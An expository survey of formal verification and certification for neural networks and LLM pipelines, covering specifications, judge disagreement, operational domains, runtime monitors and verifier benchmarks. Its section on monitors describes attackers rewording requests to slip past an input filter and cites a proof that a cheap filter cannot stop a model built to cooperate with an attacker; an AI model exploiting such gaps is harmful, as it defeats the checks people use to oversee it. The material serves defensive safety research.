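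Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, separates checking that an output meets a stated specification from checking that it is correct about the world, and attempts only the former. In one example, a medical system breaks a recommendation into separate claims, reports strong evidence for each, and gives the recommendation an overall support score of 95%. But one claim is that a patient's kidneys work well enough for a drug, and the drug's label, which the system has retrieved, contradicts it. A rule that requires 90% support would still accept the recommendation. Koomullil proposes counting contradictions separately from support, which fixes this case but still relies on a model to recognise contradictions.

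Training a model to satisfy a property can widen the gap between that property and the real goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a stand-in for the real goal improved performance on the real goal at first, but reduced it as the optimisation grew stronger. A certificate for a property is therefore less reassuring if the model was trained until it satisfied that property than if the property played no part in training.

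### Whether alignment can be specified at all

Großmann argues that no specification can capture alignment fully. People want different things, and combining their preferences requires contested choices. Even one person's behaviour is incomplete evidence of their values, and the consequences of an action may depend on facts that nobody knows. For example, an AI system might improve a protein for a medicine, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on a similar protein. Values also change, partly because people use AI, so a system can alter the standard people will judge it by.

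Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results. If any bad outcome counts as proof that the system was misaligned, the claim of misalignment becomes impossible to test. An AI system that had invented the transformer in 2000 could have been doing just what its users wanted, even if transformers went on to cause great harm. Großmann concludes that people should set the target in advance, which is an argument for writing properties down.

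The usual reply to the wider argument is that a property can be worth certifying without capturing alignment, provided it is *necessary*, meaning that any aligned system would have it. People who disagree deeply about medical ethics can still agree that a hospital's chatbot must not send patient records to strangers. One violation shows that the chatbot is not aligned, and a proof that it never sends them rules out one way of failing. Großmann accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The objection to more ambitious schemes is that their guarantees depend on a specification and a model of the world that may be wrong.

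The reply works for the patient records, but fewer properties are strictly necessary for alignment than one might expect. For example, "Never promises a refund that our policy forbids" is not strictly necessary, because consumer law may entitle a customer to a refund that the policy denies, and an aligned chatbot might then break the rule. The retailer can add an exception or limit the domain, but only for cases that someone has foreseen. Certifying any number of necessary properties would still not show that the chatbot is aligned.

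### Measuring the gap without ground truth

If people can label a sample of outputs correctly, a developer can count how often bad outputs satisfy a property. Without correct labels, the developer can still compare judges with each other. Suppose two judges label 100 replies as harmful or harmless and disagree on 30 of them. One judge must be wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them, and at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more replies.

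*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm that goes off only when no possible set of correct answers would make all the judges good enough. The alarm cannot identify the faulty judge, and it proves nothing when judges agree, since they may share a mistake. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) describes the same limit by saying that consistency can only place an upper bound on accuracy.

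The paper's own demonstration is mistaken, and the error shows how weak this evidence can be. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes from the grades alone that the two graders could not both be right more than half the time on every type of verdict. But the recorded grades are all compatible with correct totals of 5 wins for the first answer, 15 for the second and 5 ties. With those totals, each grader could be right at least 60% of the time on every type of verdict, so the alarm should not have gone off. Measured against the majority view of human experts, both graders did fall below half on at least one type of verdict, but comparing their grades could not have revealed this.

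An outside source of correct labels therefore seems necessary. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its confidence scores accurate without one. Human experts are an imperfect source, since they agreed on only about 80% of the verdicts in the benchmark behind the GPT-4 example, and on some work they cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Developers could measure a judge on easier tasks and assume that its error rate carries over. There is reason to doubt that assumption, since one judge's agreement with a human fell by almost nine percentage points when the replies drew on memory, and nobody yet knows how to test it on work that no person can grade.

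## Choosing the inputs to cover and keeping the system inside them

After writing down a property, a developer has to decide which inputs the certificate will cover. A smaller domain makes certification easier but leaves out more of the inputs that arrive in use, so the developer also needs a way to detect those inputs and handle them safely.

### Balls and boxes

Much research on certified networks uses a small *ball* around a single input, such as all pictures that differ from one photograph by at most a set amount in each pixel. Researchers can define a ball for any network with numerical inputs, whatever the numbers represent. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the properties to be verified for it let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary at once.

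A proof over a ball rules out mistakes caused by faint noise, even noise that an attacker has chosen, but it does not cover most of the ways a real scene changes. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, that stickers on a stop sign or a change in the light easily exceed any plausible distance limit, although the sign still means the same. A ball large enough to include these changes would also include pictures of other signs. One benchmark in the competition does cover camera movement, but only over distances of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Each ball also surrounds only one photograph, and the camera's next photograph will almost certainly lie outside every certified ball.

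A box over physical quantities can cover situations that nobody has recorded. The aircraft network from the earlier examples belongs to a family called ACAS Xu. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs score carrying on and turning weakly or strongly to the left or right. The family has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

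Researchers wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 checks. Some checks originally took days or never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

An engineer can read such a box and judge whether it makes sense, and a program can check with a few comparisons whether the current encounter lies inside it. But this works only when the input consists of a few meaningful numbers, and the comparisons are only as reliable as the sensors.

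### Pictures from a generative model

A camera image has far too many numbers for a physical box. Another of the competition's benchmarks avoids this problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network, a *generative model*, generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark joins the generative model to the front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs, and a box over them represents infinitely many images of the taxiway.

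The proof covers the images that the generative model can produce. If the model never produces puddles, the certificate does not cover a taxiway with puddles, even when the aircraft's position and heading are inside the box. There is also no quick way to tell whether the model could have produced a given camera image, so the system cannot easily detect when it has left its domain.

### Text and the embedding gap

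Text can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, since replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore often work with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from sentences, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues certified two small networks that each read embeddings and recognise one kind of message. One detects people asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can reliably disclose that it is one. The other detects medical questions, so that a chatbot can decline to give medical advice. For each of these messages in their data, they produced misspelt and reworded versions, turned every version into a point with 30 coordinates, rotated the axes to allow a tighter box, and drew the smallest box around the points. A verifier then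 tried to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. The competition uses 1,080 of these boxes as a benchmark called safeNLP.

Every sentence is represented by a point in the embedding space, but most points don't correspond to any sentence. A proof about a box therefore covers infinitely many points and possibly no sentence that anyone will type, apart from the one at its centre. Casadio and colleagues call this the *embedding gap*. To measure it, they generated further rewordings of the messages and counted how many fell inside any of the boxes, certified or not. They also tried plain cubes of a fixed size around each message.

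| Shape around each message | Identity questions: boxes certified | Identity questions: rewordings inside | Medical: boxes certified | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

Almost all of the smallest cubes for medical questions were certified, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 reworded questions. Boxes based on the meaning of the sentences do better than cubes of a similar volume. With a stronger verifier, and networks trained to keep the same label throughout each box, Casadio and colleagues certified 73.5% of the medical boxes and 21.9% of the identity boxes. The certified boxes contained 70.6% of the reworded medical messages and 21.7% of the reworded identity messages.

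These last figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers built the boxes and the test from the same original messages and reworded them with the same tools, so most test sentences were bound to fall inside a box. That would explain why the share of sentences covered is so close to the share of boxes certified. A patient's description of a symptom could easily fall outside every box if it used words that none of the tools would produce.

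The gap also causes errors in the other direction, when a sentence with a different meaning falls inside a box. This happened to 101 of 40,270 rewordings of sentences that were not identity questions, including "You a chump", and to none of the 12,709 in the medical data. For such a sentence, the proof guarantees that the network gives the wrong label. The rewordings can also change a sentence's meaning. The language model Vicuna turned a question about whether the chatbot was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rewordings of the identity data. One thought that only 78% still deserved their original label, and the other thought that only 70% did.

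### Templates and distributions of prompts

A *template* avoids embeddings. Suppose the retailer's chatbot answers questions of the form "Can I return [item] after [number] days?", with 2,000 items and up to 60 days. That makes 120,000 questions, and at temperature zero the retailer can check whether a property holds for all of them by running each one once. A *grammar*, a set of rules for building sentences, can describe a much larger or even infinite set, which the retailer would have to sample.

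Customers who can type freely do not write in templates, so a certificate of this kind covers few of their messages. The retailer could replace the text box with two menus. The chatbot would then never receive a question outside the domain, but customers could no longer ask about anything else.

A *distribution* of prompts, such as the messages that customers sent in October, includes odd phrasings that no template would contain and gives common questions more weight. But no single message counts as outside the distribution, so the retailer can detect a shift, such as a sudden rise in questions about a recalled product, only by looking at many messages together.

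### Operational design domains

Vehicle engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, the domain might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. When one of these conditions no longer holds, the car has to hand control to the driver or stop safely.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term for the AI component in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, and uses *operational domain* for the whole system. The paper sets objectives for developers but says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not specified which tools or methods developers should use, and that defining the two domains is still a major challenge.

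EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) on a network that maintenance crews on the ground use to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. According to EASA, the project's 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, showed that such methods can supply evidence about a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. Collins has contributed three networks for this task to the verification competition, with three kinds of property to check. Two kinds cover only inputs near a recorded measurement, for instance with 2 to 16 of the readings varying by between 5% and 40%. The third requires the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the readings lie within stated ranges, so it can cover conditions far from any recording.

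EASA also expects developers to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain. The joint report proposes dividing the domain into cells and checking that each contains enough examples. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the report does not specify how small the cells should be. The report's only demonstration of the check uses a simple grid of mission patterns and operating environments, with the result judged by eye.

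Stefani and colleagues instead counted cells for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the last 60 seconds before the closest approach into 60. With nine possible previous advisories, that makes 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data could have reached at most 3.6% of these, even if each had landed in a different cell.

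Stefani and colleagues then reduced the number of cells. Treating all previous advisories alike and holding the intruder's vertical speed fixed left 192,000 cells, and the data covered 3.36% of them. Next they removed encounters they considered harmless. If the intruder flies level and the other aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap can shrink by at most 533 feet in the last 10 seconds. They count anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so they excluded encounters with more than 633 feet of vertical separation when 10 seconds were left. They also excluded aircraft that were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells. The data covered 2.62% of these.

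Some of these reductions are riskier than others. The 633-foot limit allows for the worst the aircraft can do. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart assumes that they will keep doing so, although the network's purpose is to tell the pilot to change course. If an aircraft is just below the intruder and descending, mistaken advice to climb could cause a collision. Treating the previous advisories alike is also risky, because the network takes the previous advisory as an input and could respond well after one and badly after another.

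Even full coverage would not establish correct behaviour. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a cell counts as covered once it contains a single test example, whether or not the network handled that example correctly.

Counting cells also becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. In 2023, Weissensteiner and colleagues proposed grouping similar automated driving scenarios so that developers can test fewer of them. Stefani and colleagues object that this ignores interactions between conditions, such as rain that is dangerous only at high speed.

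### Monitors, rejection and fallback

A *domain monitor* checks each input at run time and rejects those outside the certified domain. A rejected input goes to a fallback, which might be a simpler program, a person or a refusal to answer. For ACAS Xu, the monitor only compares a few numbers with their limits. A monitor for safeNLP could compute a message's embedding and check whether it lies in a certified box. This check is exact, but at the coverage Casadio and colleagues measured, it would reject nearly four in five of the reworded identity questions.

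Many domains have no boundary that a program can check directly. For these, developers use an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those above a threshold. The score might be the distance to the nearest training examples or a measure of how unsure the network is. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. Developers can count how many ordinary inputs the detector wrongly rejects, but it is much harder to measure how many unfamiliar inputs it misses, because developers can test it only on the kinds they have thought of.

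Casadio and colleagues also tested their networks on an easier version of the task, and the error rates show how much the threshold and the wording matter. Each network filtered for one kind of message and was trained on examples that were and were not of that kind. The ordinary filter for identity questions missed 8.7% of them in the original test set and 28.1% when rewordings were added. After robust training, it missed 1.4% and 5.3%, but false alarms rose from 4.3% to 15% of the messages it flagged in the original test. With a larger embedding model, a robustly trained filter missed only 0.2%, but about 40% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. A filter has to use one threshold for all messages, so a developer cannot combine the lowest miss rate from one version with the lowest false-alarm rate from another.

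Under certain conditions, a network that may decline to answer can have a guarantee for every possible input. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a method that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. The method declines to answer if it finds two rules that both fit all the training examples but give different answers for the new input. Suppose the correct rule is a single threshold between 0 and 1, and the training examples show 0.3 as acceptable and 0.4 as unacceptable. Thresholds of 0.32 and 0.38 both fit but classify 0.35 differently, so the method declines. Every threshold that fits classifies 0.2 as acceptable, and the correct threshold is one of them, so that answer must be right.

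With enough training examples, the method rarely declines on inputs like those in training. The guarantee depends on the correct rule being among the candidates and on the training labels being right. Both assumptions are easy to understand when the rule is a threshold, but nobody can confirm that a set of neural networks contains the correct rule for recognising harmful requests. It is also hard to find two networks that fit all the data but disagree on a given input.

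Marinov and Fitzgerald also present a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter using much less compute than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful input if the model's maker built the model to cooperate with an attacker.

Rejecting an input helps only if the fallback is safe. A chatbot can pass a message to a member of staff, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A system can also fail to stick to a refusal. When Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, to answer medical questions only with a fixed refusal, it sometimes wrote the refusal and then gave explicit medical advice.

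### How much gets past the monitor

Let *p* be the failure rate on inputs inside the domain, *q* the share of inputs that fall outside it, and *m* the share of those outside inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts. Assume for now that the fallback never fails. Each failure then happens on an input that the monitor accepted, which was either inside the domain or outside it. Failures inside the domain make up at most *p* of all inputs. Failures outside make up at most *qm*, even if the system fails on every outside input that it accepts. So:

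overall failure rate ≤ *p* + *qm*

Suppose 2% of requests fall outside the domain and the monitor misses 5% of those. Then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so 0.1% of requests are uncovered, or 200 a month if the system receives 200,000. If *p* was also 0.1%, a proof that the system never fails inside the domain would only halve the limit, from 0.2% to 0.1%. Any further improvement would have to come from a wider domain or a better monitor.

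The monitor also creates work for the staff. If it wrongly rejects 3% of the requests inside the domain, it sends 2.94% of all requests to the fallback by mistake and another 1.9% correctly. The staff then have to answer 4.84% of all requests, or 9,680 a month. If they also make mistakes, the limit has to rise by their failure rate multiplied by 4.84%.

The calculation treats *q* and *m* as fixed, but an attacker can change both. Someone who sends only requests from outside the domain raises *q* to 100% for their own traffic, and 5% of those requests get through. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker would need 20 attempts on average. An attacker who learns from each rejection would probably need fewer.

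### Coverage of future use

Before release, nobody can observe what share of future inputs will fall outside the domain. The domain's size is a poor guide to this share, as it was for strings of tokens. The boxes that contained 47.7% of the reworded identity questions together filled about 6 × 10^−23 of the volume of the smallest box around all the training data. Counting cells, as Stefani and colleagues do, suits a regulator who wants no gaps, but it does not predict how often inputs will fall into one. Developers can estimate this from records of past use.

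Such records also help estimate how often new kinds of input will appear. Suppose the retailer sorts 10,000 messages from October into narrow topics and finds 150 topics that occur exactly once. A message picked at random from these has a 1.5% chance of being the only one on its topic, so the next message has roughly a 1.5% chance of raising a new topic. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it assumes that the next message comes from the same distribution as the previous ones. A new product, a new group of users or a newly discovered way to trick the chatbot would break that assumption. It remains an open question how to measure coverage of future use when that use changes. The retailer can repeat the count every month, but will learn of a new kind of message only after customers have started to send it.

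## Proving a property for every input in a region

Once a developer has chosen a property and a region of inputs, a verifier can try to prove the property for every input in the region at once. The main technique is *bound propagation*, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in the region. If every output within the final limits satisfies the property, the verifier has proved it. The steps are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work out by hand:

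*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

The input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the property is that *y* is never negative. When *x* is at most 0.5, the second term is zero and *y* equals *x*. Above 0.5, both terms rise at the same rate, so *y* stays at 0.5. The output *y* therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the property holds. A verifier must prove this without plotting the function, since nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs.

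### Intervals

*Interval bound propagation* replaces every number in the calculation with its lowest and highest possible values. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The quantity *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the highest value of the second term from the lowest value of the first gives 0 − 0.5, so *y* is at least −0.5. This bound is true but too weak to prove the property, because interval arithmetic does not account for both terms containing the same *x*. For *y* to equal −0.5, *x* would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

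Computing interval bounds is very fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. Agarwal's fast verifier used them on a toy network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. It certified up to 49% of a square region, but the bounds were inconclusive for a box covering 64% of the square. For the whole square, they guaranteed only that the output was at least 0.0002, far below the required 0.5.

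This gap mostly reflects how crude intervals are, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation that a sound and fast verifier must be incomplete. The 32 units switch on or off along at most 32 straight lines, which cut the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. A program could find the lowest output in a fraction of a second by checking the corners of the pieces. The rule may also be false for part of the square, since the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid. In that case, no sound verifier could certify the whole square.

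### Splitting the region

In the hand-worked example, interval bounds can prove the property once the region is cut at *x* = 0.5. In the lower half, the second term is always zero, so *y* is at least 0. In the upper half, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so *y* is at least 0.

*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier computes limits for the region. If they neither prove nor disprove the property, it splits the region and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

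Halving every input range works well for networks such as ACAS Xu, whose five inputs give 32 boxes. A small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving them all would give 2^3072 boxes. For images, verifiers usually split on the units instead. If a ReLU unit's input could be positive or negative, the verifier treats the two cases separately. In the negative case the unit outputs zero, and in the positive case it passes its input on unchanged. In the example, this is the same as cutting at *x* = 0.5.

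Once the verifier has fixed every unit in this way, the network is linear and a standard method finds its exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. The problem is NP-complete, and the number of cases can double with every unit, but good limits often settle a case long before the verifier has fixed all the units.

Other complete solvers organise the search differently. *Mixed-integer programming* represents each undecided unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. The verifier NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records why and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

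### Linear bounds

A verifier can also prove the example without splitting, by keeping *x* in the formula. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so the second term, ReLU(*x* − 0.5), is at most 0.5*x*. The first term equals *x*, because *x* is never negative. So *y* ≥ *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x*, which is at least 0.

More generally, suppose a unit's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. Then:

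α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The CROWN method replaces each unit in a network with lines of this kind. It then works backwards from the output, substituting one layer into the next, to get a bound on the output that is linear in the input and whose worst case over a box of inputs is easy to find.

In the example, α did not affect the lower limit, but it does affect the upper one. Using the lower line for the second term gives *y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 0.5), which is at most 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the limit is 1, and with α = 1 it is 0.5, which is exact. CROWN sets slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts them step by step to tighten the final limit, much as training adjusts weights. β-CROWN adds the information gained from splitting.

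*Zonotopes* are another common way to track shared inputs. Each value is written as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Here *x* is 0.5 + 0.5*e*, and a second unknown *f* covers the uncertainty about the second ReLU. The *e* parts of the two terms partly cancel, which gives *y* = 0.375 + 0.25*e* − 0.125*f*.

| Method | Limits on *y* |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 |
| Intervals, split at *x* = 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
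| Zonotope | 0 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 |

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 verification competition. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools again combined linear bounds, computed on a graphics processor (GPU), with branch and bound.

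Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly running Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, so writing a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes a team several years. Their group's older tool, nnenum, solved 1,378 instances, though it entered only about half as many benchmarks.

The 94% depends on which instances were chosen, so it is not a general measure of what verifiers can handle. Almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 weights each. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it, which probably favours problems that their tools can already handle. Some proposers also filter their instances. Those who proposed the vision transformer benchmark discarded pictures for which an attack found a counterexample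 and pictures that a simple version of CROWN could certify. The share solved on that benchmark therefore does not estimate the share of ordinary pictures that a verifier could certify.

The vision transformers are very small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Each colour value can vary by 1/255 of its full range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The proposers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The benchmark with 138 million weights has just 18 instances, and some of these let only one pixel vary, so most of the network's values hardly change. It is hard to judge difficulty from the number of weights without also knowing how much the input varies.

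Comparison with a deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, shows more clearly what the advanced methods add. SuperSimple runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops there even if the instance is unresolved. It solved 46% of the instances. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. This suggests that most counterexamples were easy to find and that the more elaborate tools led mainly because they found more proofs.

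### Training networks that are easier to certify

If the limits on a network's outputs are too loose, a developer can change the network through *certified training*. The training program computes limits for a ball around each training picture and adjusts the weights until even the worst output within those limits is correct. This pushes many ReLU units to stay either on or off throughout the ball, so the verifier has fewer cases to split.

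Albarghouthi describes a theorem that for any network, there is another that computes nearly the same function and has nearly exact interval bounds. The theorem makes this approach look promising, but it does not help training find such a network, and the known construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the domain.

Certified training lowers accuracy, and verification can still take a lot of work afterwards. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the competition's benchmarks, trained six image classifiers with a recent method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. A picture counts towards certified accuracy if the verifier proves that the network gives the correct label to every input within the given radius of it. CIFAR-10 has ten categories of picture and TinyImageNet has 200.

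| Test pictures and radius | Network | Correct without changes | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

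Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Run one after another, these alone would take about 35 days and produce no answer. They also make it impossible to say which network is more robust. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network is robust on between 60.3% and 74.6% of the pictures, and the narrower network on between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how the unsolved tasks would turn out. The wide network could easily be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

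The loss of accuracy is harder to fix with more computing power. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas the two trained for a radius of 8/255 correctly classify fewer than 60%. A developer who needs such a certificate has to accept many more mistakes.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition counted 955 incorrect results from a new tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple and 10 from ACT. SobolBox had two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. The other five tools, including Vibecheck, had none. These counts include cases in which a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one, so an incorrect result is not necessarily a false proof. Agate's author attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

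A count of zero incorrect results is weak evidence that a tool is sound. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. An unsound tool can therefore have few recorded errors. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer says that such verdicts are not sound. SobolBox reported 204 properties as true, yet only two of its results of any kind were counted as incorrect. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code, as SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN do.

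Some benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logical formulas into networks. Half of the formulas have a known solution, and the other half are known to have none. ACT uses a check that takes less computation and works on any network. It runs the network on particular inputs and looks for values outside the limits it has computed, any of which would reveal a mistake. These tests can find bugs in a verifier but can't show that it has none.

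Rounding can make a proof wrong about a program even if the verifier has no bug. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 is zero, but most computers give about 5.6 × 10^−17. A proof in exact arithmetic that this output never exceeds zero would therefore not hold for the program. A verifier can account for rounding in its own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and PyRAT offers this on ordinary processors. However, the deployed network may still add its numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result.

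The competition's stricter rule for counterexamples has not fully solved this problem, because it applies only to the input. If a counterexample's output missed its limits by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported it still received full points, and another tool that had reported a proof of the same property kept its points despite the contradiction. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might fail on a different computer.

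### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a verdict that the property holds usually comes with no proof, so the user has to trust the verifier's entire code. *Proof-producing* verifiers address this by outputting a proof that a much simpler program can check.

In the hand-worked example, let *h* stand for the second ReLU. The proof consists of the facts *y* = *x* − *h*, *h* ≤ 0.5*x* and *x* ≥ 0, and the instruction to substitute the bound on *h* into the first equation and add half of the last inequality. This gives *y* ≥ 0, so *y* cannot be negative. The checker must confirm that the line 0.5*x* lies above the ReLU and then do the arithmetic, which it can do in exact fractions to avoid rounding. If the verifier split the region, the proof must also list the parts, and the checker must confirm that they cover the whole region.

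A proof from branch and bound can be very long because it needs an entry for every part. But the checker can be short enough for a person to read, and it does not matter who or what wrote the verifier. This is especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because an AI agent wrote most of its code. Isac and colleagues published a proof-producing method for neural networks in 2022. The competition does not yet require such proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

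### Cutting the network into pieces

Verifying a large network all at once may be impractical, so researchers have also tried to verify it piece by piece. In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, the verifier cuts the network at some layer and chooses a set *S* of possible values there. It proves that the first piece always produces values in *S*, then that the second piece satisfies the property for every value in *S*. Together these prove the property for the whole network. Duong, Shriver and colleagues use this approach in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*.

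The difficulty is choosing *S*. Suppose we cut the network in the hand-worked example just after the two ReLUs. If *S* allows the first ReLU's output to be anything from 0 to 1 and the second's to be anything from 0 to 0.5, the second piece can still output −0.5 and the proof fails. If *S* instead requires the second ReLU's output never to exceed the first's, the proof for the second piece takes one line. But the verifier must then prove that the first piece satisfies this relation, which in this case is as hard as the original problem. Cutting helps when a simple relation between the values at the cut is enough, but in a deep network such a relation may not exist.

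### What researchers have verified for transformers

Verifying a transformer requires bounding products of two quantities that both vary, a difficulty that ReLU networks do not have. These products arise in the *attention* step, where the model computes a query and a key (both lists of numbers) for each token. To score how much weight one token should give another, the model multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called *softmax* then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

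Suppose a query entry *q* and a key entry *k* each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is then at most *q* − *k* + 1 and also at most *k* − *q* + 1. At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the product is −1, which the second bound matches exactly, while the first gives 3. The reverse holds at *q* = −1 and *k* = 1. Taking the smaller bound at each point would be tighter than using either bound alone, but the result is piecewise linear rather than linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially over many layers.

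In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the fold as a ReLU and apply the usual linear bounds to it. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the two limits, and the verifier can tune the weight for each product as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. They tested the method on ten transformers, with up to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. They looked for the largest change to one word's embedding that the verifier could certify. On six-layer models, the tuned method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by an earlier method that always used the same one of the two limits. The two methods performed about equally on some one-layer models, which suggests that small errors in the limits accumulate with depth.

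Softmax is another difficulty because ordinary zonotopes cannot describe its outputs precisely, as Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*. Zonotopes with added linear constraints and yes-or-no choices can, but existing implementations take exponential time and are impractical for large models.

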